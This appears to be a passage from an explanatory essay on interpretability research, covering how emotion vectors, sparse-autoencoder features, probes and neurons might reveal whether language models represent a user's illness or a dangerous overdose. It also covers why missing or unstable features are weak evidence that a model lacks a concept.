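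*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for Anthropic's description of these patterns as "functional emotions". It argues that the patterns affect the model's output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. This dispute doesn't affect the dose result, which requires only that the "afraid" vector respond to the danger or to the coming reply.

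### Whose emotion it is

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors "do not by themselves persistently track the emotional state of any particular entity". The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. If the user followed the overdose message with a request for a soup recipe, the activation of the "afraid" vector might fall while the drug was still in the user's body, and a monitor that checked only the latest message could miss the emergency.

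The model can still bind an emotion to a particular person and retrieve it later. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different things, followed by a sentence that refers to both. At each reference, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This is close to the two-speaker test that the prompt about John lacked. But the texts named each emotion, whereas the model would have to infer the danger of an overdose from the dose.

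The researchers mostly failed to find a more persistent signal. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues where a speaker's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its activity was very low and the highest-scoring passages contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model may store a lasting emotion in a form that the classifier couldn't detect, or retrieve it through attention when needed.

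The researchers also tested whether the model represents the user's emotions separately from the assistant's. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI with randomly assigned emotions, then computed vectors for each participant's emotion during each participant's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the AI was speaking, and the same was true of the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. But the current-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker vectors. The results were similar when the participants were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, rather than the user from the assistant.

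A search for features about "the user" could miss information about an ill user, because the model might represent illness relative to who is speaking. The information might be in a feature for the current speaker's illness while the user is writing, and in a feature for the other speaker's illness while the assistant is replying. Templeton and colleagues describe a similar case in a model that plays the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a representation of black and white pieces, but the model represented which pieces belonged to the current player and which to the opponent.

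The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to that speaker. When the researchers steered replies to a simple greeting with the current-speaker version of "afraid", the model wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker version, it reassured the user that they were safe. The current-speaker vector most similar to the other-speaker "afraid" vector was "valiant", with a cosine similarity of 0.27. So a vector for the user's emotion may also include the response to it. For the cheerful Tylenol message, the other-speaker vectors might indicate happiness while "terrified" indicated danger. Measuring both on the same message would show whether the model represents the user's mood and the danger separately.

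Some users play down their symptoms, as the one with chest pains did. Sofroniew and colleagues also built vectors from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but shows another. These were active when the context implied an emotion that the speaker didn't express, such as when someone who might be angry said "it's okay". Steering with the fear version made a character who had received a death threat deny being afraid. So the vectors seem to represent concealing an emotion rather than feeling it. It would be worth testing whether they respond when a user dismisses a physical symptom.

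In one hypothetical conversation, a user says they plan to kill themselves that night. The "desperate" vector is extremely active on the user's message and throughout the reply, and it peaks on direct appeals, such as asking the user to call a crisis line. The "loving" vector is most active on the warmer parts of the reply. The activity of "desperate" could help detect an emergency, but that alone isn't enough to tell whether the vector reflects the user's despair or the urgency of the assistant's response.

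### What fired when Claude was asked about itself

SAE features offer less evidence about the user. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on text that included no chats between a human and an assistant, and the published example texts include none either. The dictionaries could learn a feature for an ill person from novels, news and medical articles. They would have had few examples from which to learn a feature specifically for a user who is ill, so they could lack one even if the model represented that concept.

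The researchers did check which features fired when a user asked the model about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?" They excluded features that also fired on a question about the weather. Twelve features remained at the top of the list, including these:

| Feature | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1M/620196 | Saying "I'm fine", or something else positive but insincere, when asked how one is |
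| 1M/885402 | Ghosts, souls, angels and other non-physical beings |
| 1M/566660 | Androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings |
| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency |
| 1M/383983 | Employees doing a service job |
| 1M/626060 | Speakers or writers referring to themselves |

The other six concern robots with gendered pronouns, AI that threatens humanity, confinement, reported speech, negation and fictional characters who realise they are fictional. None of the twelve describes the human in the conversation as having a body. The closest is the "I'm fine" feature, but it concerns whoever is answering the question, in this case the assistant.

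That is weak evidence that the dictionary has no features for the user's body. The questions were about the assistant, so there was no reason for an illness feature to fire. The weather question also came from a human, so excluding the features it activated could have removed a general feature for the user. A better search would use the same method on "I've had chest pains since this morning" and exclude features that fire on "I've had visitors since this morning".

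Features learned without chat data can still work in chats. Feature 1M/80091 fires on web text about dialogue and assistants, and also on conversations with Claude. When the researchers set it to −2 times its maximum, the model introduced itself as "a person who is here to help you". Similarly, the emotion vectors came from stories but still responded to users' messages. The lack of chat data is therefore a bigger problem for finding features that occur only in chats than for using features of illness in general.

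### Searching for the user's condition

Later SAEs reduce the training gap. Those for the chat versions of Gemma 3, for example, were trained partly on real users' prompts. But an SAE trained on chats may still learn a general feature for overdoses rather than one for a user who has taken an overdose.

Several studies have looked for information about the person who wrote a text, though not always with ordinary SAE features. Sofroniew and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that models contain internal "user models" with information such as age and gender, and that changing this information alters the model's behaviour. This is evidence that models represent some of a user's characteristics, but it doesn't cover symptoms.

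*Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) comes closer to illness. It describes an SAE trained to predict people's scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, from a model's activations on their written answers to eight open-ended questions. For each person, the researchers averaged the activations just after the answers. This links activations to people's reports of their own health. But training on the scores could itself have made features form around depression. A catalog feature for depression would be better evidence that the concept stands out without labels.

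*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies SAEs to classifiers that detect suicidal thoughts in text, not to chat assistants. It measures how well the directions for different topics separate, and cautions that this doesn't establish whether those directions affect a model's predictions. There is somewhat better evidence that the suicide-related feature in Gemma-2-2B affects the model's output, because increasing the feature changed it. Neither result shows whether a feature can distinguish a user's own suicidal thoughts from a question about a friend, which a support service would need to do.

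A model can also use a fact about the user's body that isn't in the current message. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models so that they had to infer the user's gender, then tested them on 400 two-choice questions, some about the user's chromosomes or iron needs. These questions test the models' answers, not which features contain the information, but they suggest a way to test for a lasting representation of an overdose.

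In one test, the user could report taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, discuss something unrelated, and then ask, "Is it all right to have wine with dinner?" The safe answer depends on the earlier dose, so a feature that became active again at this question only after the larger dose would be a good candidate for a representation of the overdose. Repeating the test with the user's sister taking the drug would show whether the feature is specific to the user. If the user then asked about wine for themselves, a feature for their own overdose should stay inactive.

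## What a missing or unstable feature shows

Anthropic's published tables contain no feature for a burn or a broken bone, and a search of Gemma Scope found no injury feature that separates accidents from assaults. Such a gap could mean that the model doesn't represent the concept, but it could also come from the dictionary's size, its training text or the search method.

### How common a disease has to be

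Templeton and colleagues measured how dictionary size affects which concepts get a feature. They took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. To check whether a concept had a feature, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt containing the concept and selected the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each feature fires on, and a human rater decided whether any description was specifically about the concept.

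In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was about one over the number of live features:

| Dictionary | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | about 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4M | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

Twelve million tokens is roughly the length of a hundred novels. As an invented example, suppose sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, appears once in 8 million tokens and kuru, a brain disease, once in 100 million. Sarcoidosis would probably have a feature in the largest dictionary but not in the other two. Kuru would be about eight times too rare to have an even chance of a feature in the largest dictionary. A dictionary would need around 100 million live features to give it that chance.

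Templeton and colleagues chose single words with few other common meanings, so that counting the word would roughly count the concept. They didn't test diseases, which are harder to count. "Shingles" also means roof tiles, so its count would be too high. Motor neurone disease is also called "ALS" and "Lou Gehrig's disease", so a count of any one name would be too low. Writers may also describe a way of dying without naming it, as in "he went under and didn't come up".

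The rater also applied a strict standard. A feature didn't count as a feature for Richard Feynman if its description gave him only as an example of a mid-20th-century physicist, but it barely qualified if the description said "especially Richard Feynman". By that standard, kuru would have no feature even if a feature for "rare brain diseases such as kuru" fired on every mention of kuru.

A dictionary could cover rarer diseases without being larger if fewer of its features were dead. Simon and colleagues trace dead features to a few entries in the activation vector that are large on every input. Subtracting the average activation before training eliminated dead features in every model they tested. If all 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary had been live, the rule would give a disease mentioned about once in 34 million tokens an even chance of having its own feature, though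 the SAE would also have needed enough text to learn such features.

### Knowledge without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found that the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. About 13 boroughs that the model could list therefore had no feature.

A disease could lack a feature in the same way. The model might represent it with a combination of features, such as ones for inherited disorders, muscles and childhood, or in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A simple check is to ask the model about the disease. If it answers well, the SAE's dictionary is missing something the model knows, but a bad answer would be inconclusive because a model can represent something and fail to use it, as Qwen 2.5 7B did with hazards in patients' messages.

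The SAE's training text may matter too. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept has to be common in the model's training text or in the SAE's to get a feature, because the two were very similar. If the SAE's text matters, training an SAE on hospital notes should produce features for conditions that are too rare in web text to get them otherwise.

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, used 38,427 hospital notes to train SAEs on a small model that assigns diagnosis codes to patients' records. The model had treated the word "and" as evidence for a wound infection after surgery, which looked like a mistake. But an SAE feature for wounds failing to heal was active on that word. The model processes text in both directions, so its representation of "and" can include information from the words on either side. Someone who checked only the word "wound" could have missed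 the feature.

### Two training runs on the same data

A feature that a search finds may belong to one training run rather than to the model. SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

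Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each for the small model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activations well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run would produce the same feature.

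The features that fired least often were the least likely to be shared, although some frequent ones were not shared either. Going by frequency alone, the bruise feature in Gemma 3 27B is less likely to reappear after retraining than feature 5783 in Gemma-2-9B, a general injury feature. The bruise feature fires on 0.002% of tokens, while feature 5783 fires on nearly 1%.

The results also depend on the training method. SAEs trained with a penalty on total feature strength, like Anthropic's, had a larger share of features that recurred across seeds than SAEs that keep only the K strongest features, like OpenAI's. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share, and both companies' dictionaries have millions of features, so these percentages may not apply to them.

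Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the collection can't provide an independent check. The shared seed may partly explain why neighbouring layers of Gemma-2-2B have similar injury features.

Features that don't reappear may still reflect something stable in the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable features rarely recur individually but tend to fall within the same regions of the activations from run to run. Suppose one run learns features for cuts, burns and bruises, with directions at right angles to each other. Another run might learn a feature for skin injuries that points equally towards all three. Its cosine similarity with each would be 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is too low to count as shared, but it would lie within the space that the three span. The two runs would divide up the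 same information in the model differently.

The same paper found that unstable features matter less to the model's predictions and respond more often to rare surface wording. A feature that fires on a single uncommon medical term is therefore weak evidence for a medical concept.

More training text makes features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens of training, compared with 29% after 50 million. But a single feature from an SAE trained on 5 million tokens could detect a chosen concept about as accurately as one from the reference. Two SAEs can therefore both have a good feature for a concept even if few of their features match.

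### Metastasis in three dictionaries

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, list similar features from three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. They trained a temporal SAE, which encourages some features to stay steady from one token to the next, and a Matryoshka SAE, in which one group of features must rebuild the activations alone before the rest add detail. The third dictionary is another Matryoshka SAE, from Neuronpedia. These are the closest matches to illness and the body:

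| Temporal | Matryoshka | Neuronpedia's Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| metastasis and related disease concepts | metastasis and related concepts | tumors and tumor progression |
| medical case reports | medical research studies | medical treatment and procedures |
| vaccines | vaccines | viruses, their genetic material and laboratory processes |
| breastfeeding and milk | breastfeeding and diapers | milk and mastitis in dairy production |

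Metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body, is the best match. Two of its three labels mention it, and the third is about tumour progression. The features for medical reports match only loosely, and the last row pairs human mothers with cows.

This is some evidence that features for cancer don't depend on one training method. But Bhalla and colleagues searched for corresponding features, and their list compares labels rather than directions. The list also pairs Colorado with Ohio. The temporal SAE's label in that row is "words related to Colorado or colon", which suggests that the feature responds to spelling rather than to a state or an organ.

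Features with related labels can also differ in their effects. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma with two features, one for medical case reports from the temporal SAE and one for medical research from their Matryoshka SAE. At the highest strength they show, steering with the temporal feature still produced a readable report about a 42-year-old smoker, while steering with the Matryoshka feature produced a long string of digits.

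### Known and unknown concepts

Someone who already knows which condition to look for can train a probe without a dictionary. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than probes built on SAE features, especially on types of prompt absent from the training examples.

Peng and colleagues describe a broader test of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers that used Gemma-2-9B's SAE features did no better than ones that used the model's activations directly, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. One likely reason is that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out some information in the activations, as seems to have happened in the hospital study.

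These tests all start from a chosen concept, so Peng and colleagues don't treat them as evidence against using SAEs to discover concepts. Their examples of discovered concepts include visual deficits, meningitis symptoms and the dangers of bleach and ammonia, all from features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. Similarly, a researcher with a probe for injuries would have had no reason to look for Gemma's feature for animal patients.

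This is a good argument for exploring with SAEs, but it doesn't make an unsuccessful search more informative. If no feature for kuru turns up, a probe trained on descriptions of kuru and similar brain diseases would be a better test of whether the model distinguishes them. The descriptions would need to match in length and style, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising who wrote them.

### The return to neurons

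In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Anthropic argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. One advantage of neurons over SAE features is that they are part of the model, so they don't change with the random seed used to train a separate dictionary.

The evidence in 2024 had favoured features over neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of a random sample of features had activations that did not correlate above 0.3 with those of any neuron. The neurons they inspected typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

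Cammarata argues that a neuron's seemingly unrelated uses often develop from one another, as when one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata also trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller models covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of mixing unrelated things. If language models work the same way, a model without a neuron for wrist fractures would probably have a broader neuron for fractures or injuries.

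In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that written descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so even a vague description could do well.

Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it contributes to the output as well as by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". Its single function is therefore to produce a word rather than to represent a person. A neuron that adds "fracture" could likewise fire for both a broken wrist and cracked limestone, so neurons need the same tests of meaning and wording as features do.

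Shone and Dunlap also found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts. Researchers looking for preeclampsia should therefore look for a group of neurons, perhaps including ones for pregnancy and blood pressure. The group could be larger in bigger models. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, by inneratom-ai's count.

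Neurons don't replace probes for known concepts either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some researchers are unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

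### Conclusions that survive a change of method

Two studies using different methods found evidence that models can separate medical emergencies from less urgent cases. One used a probe on SAE features and the other used a probe on a different model's activations, although writing style may explain part of the second result. The emotion vectors used to measure Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to a larger dose of Tylenol came from averages over stories, so that result doesn't depend on a dictionary.

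The preeclampsia result depends partly on the dictionary, because another training run might divide the disease into different features. But suppressing the original features did change Haiku's question and its likely diagnosis. Repeating the experiment with a dictionary trained from a new seed, or with neurons instead of features, would show whether the intermediate step appears again.

Claims about how finely a model divides up the body are the least secure, because a dictionary might have one feature for wounds or separate ones for cuts, burns and bruises, depending on its size, seed and training text. The search of Gemma Scope's labels couldn't settle whether Gemma separates accidents from assaults. To find out, researchers could train a probe on matched sentences such as "he tripped and broke his wrist" and "she pushed him and broke his wrist", then test it on injuries and wording that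 weren't in its training data.
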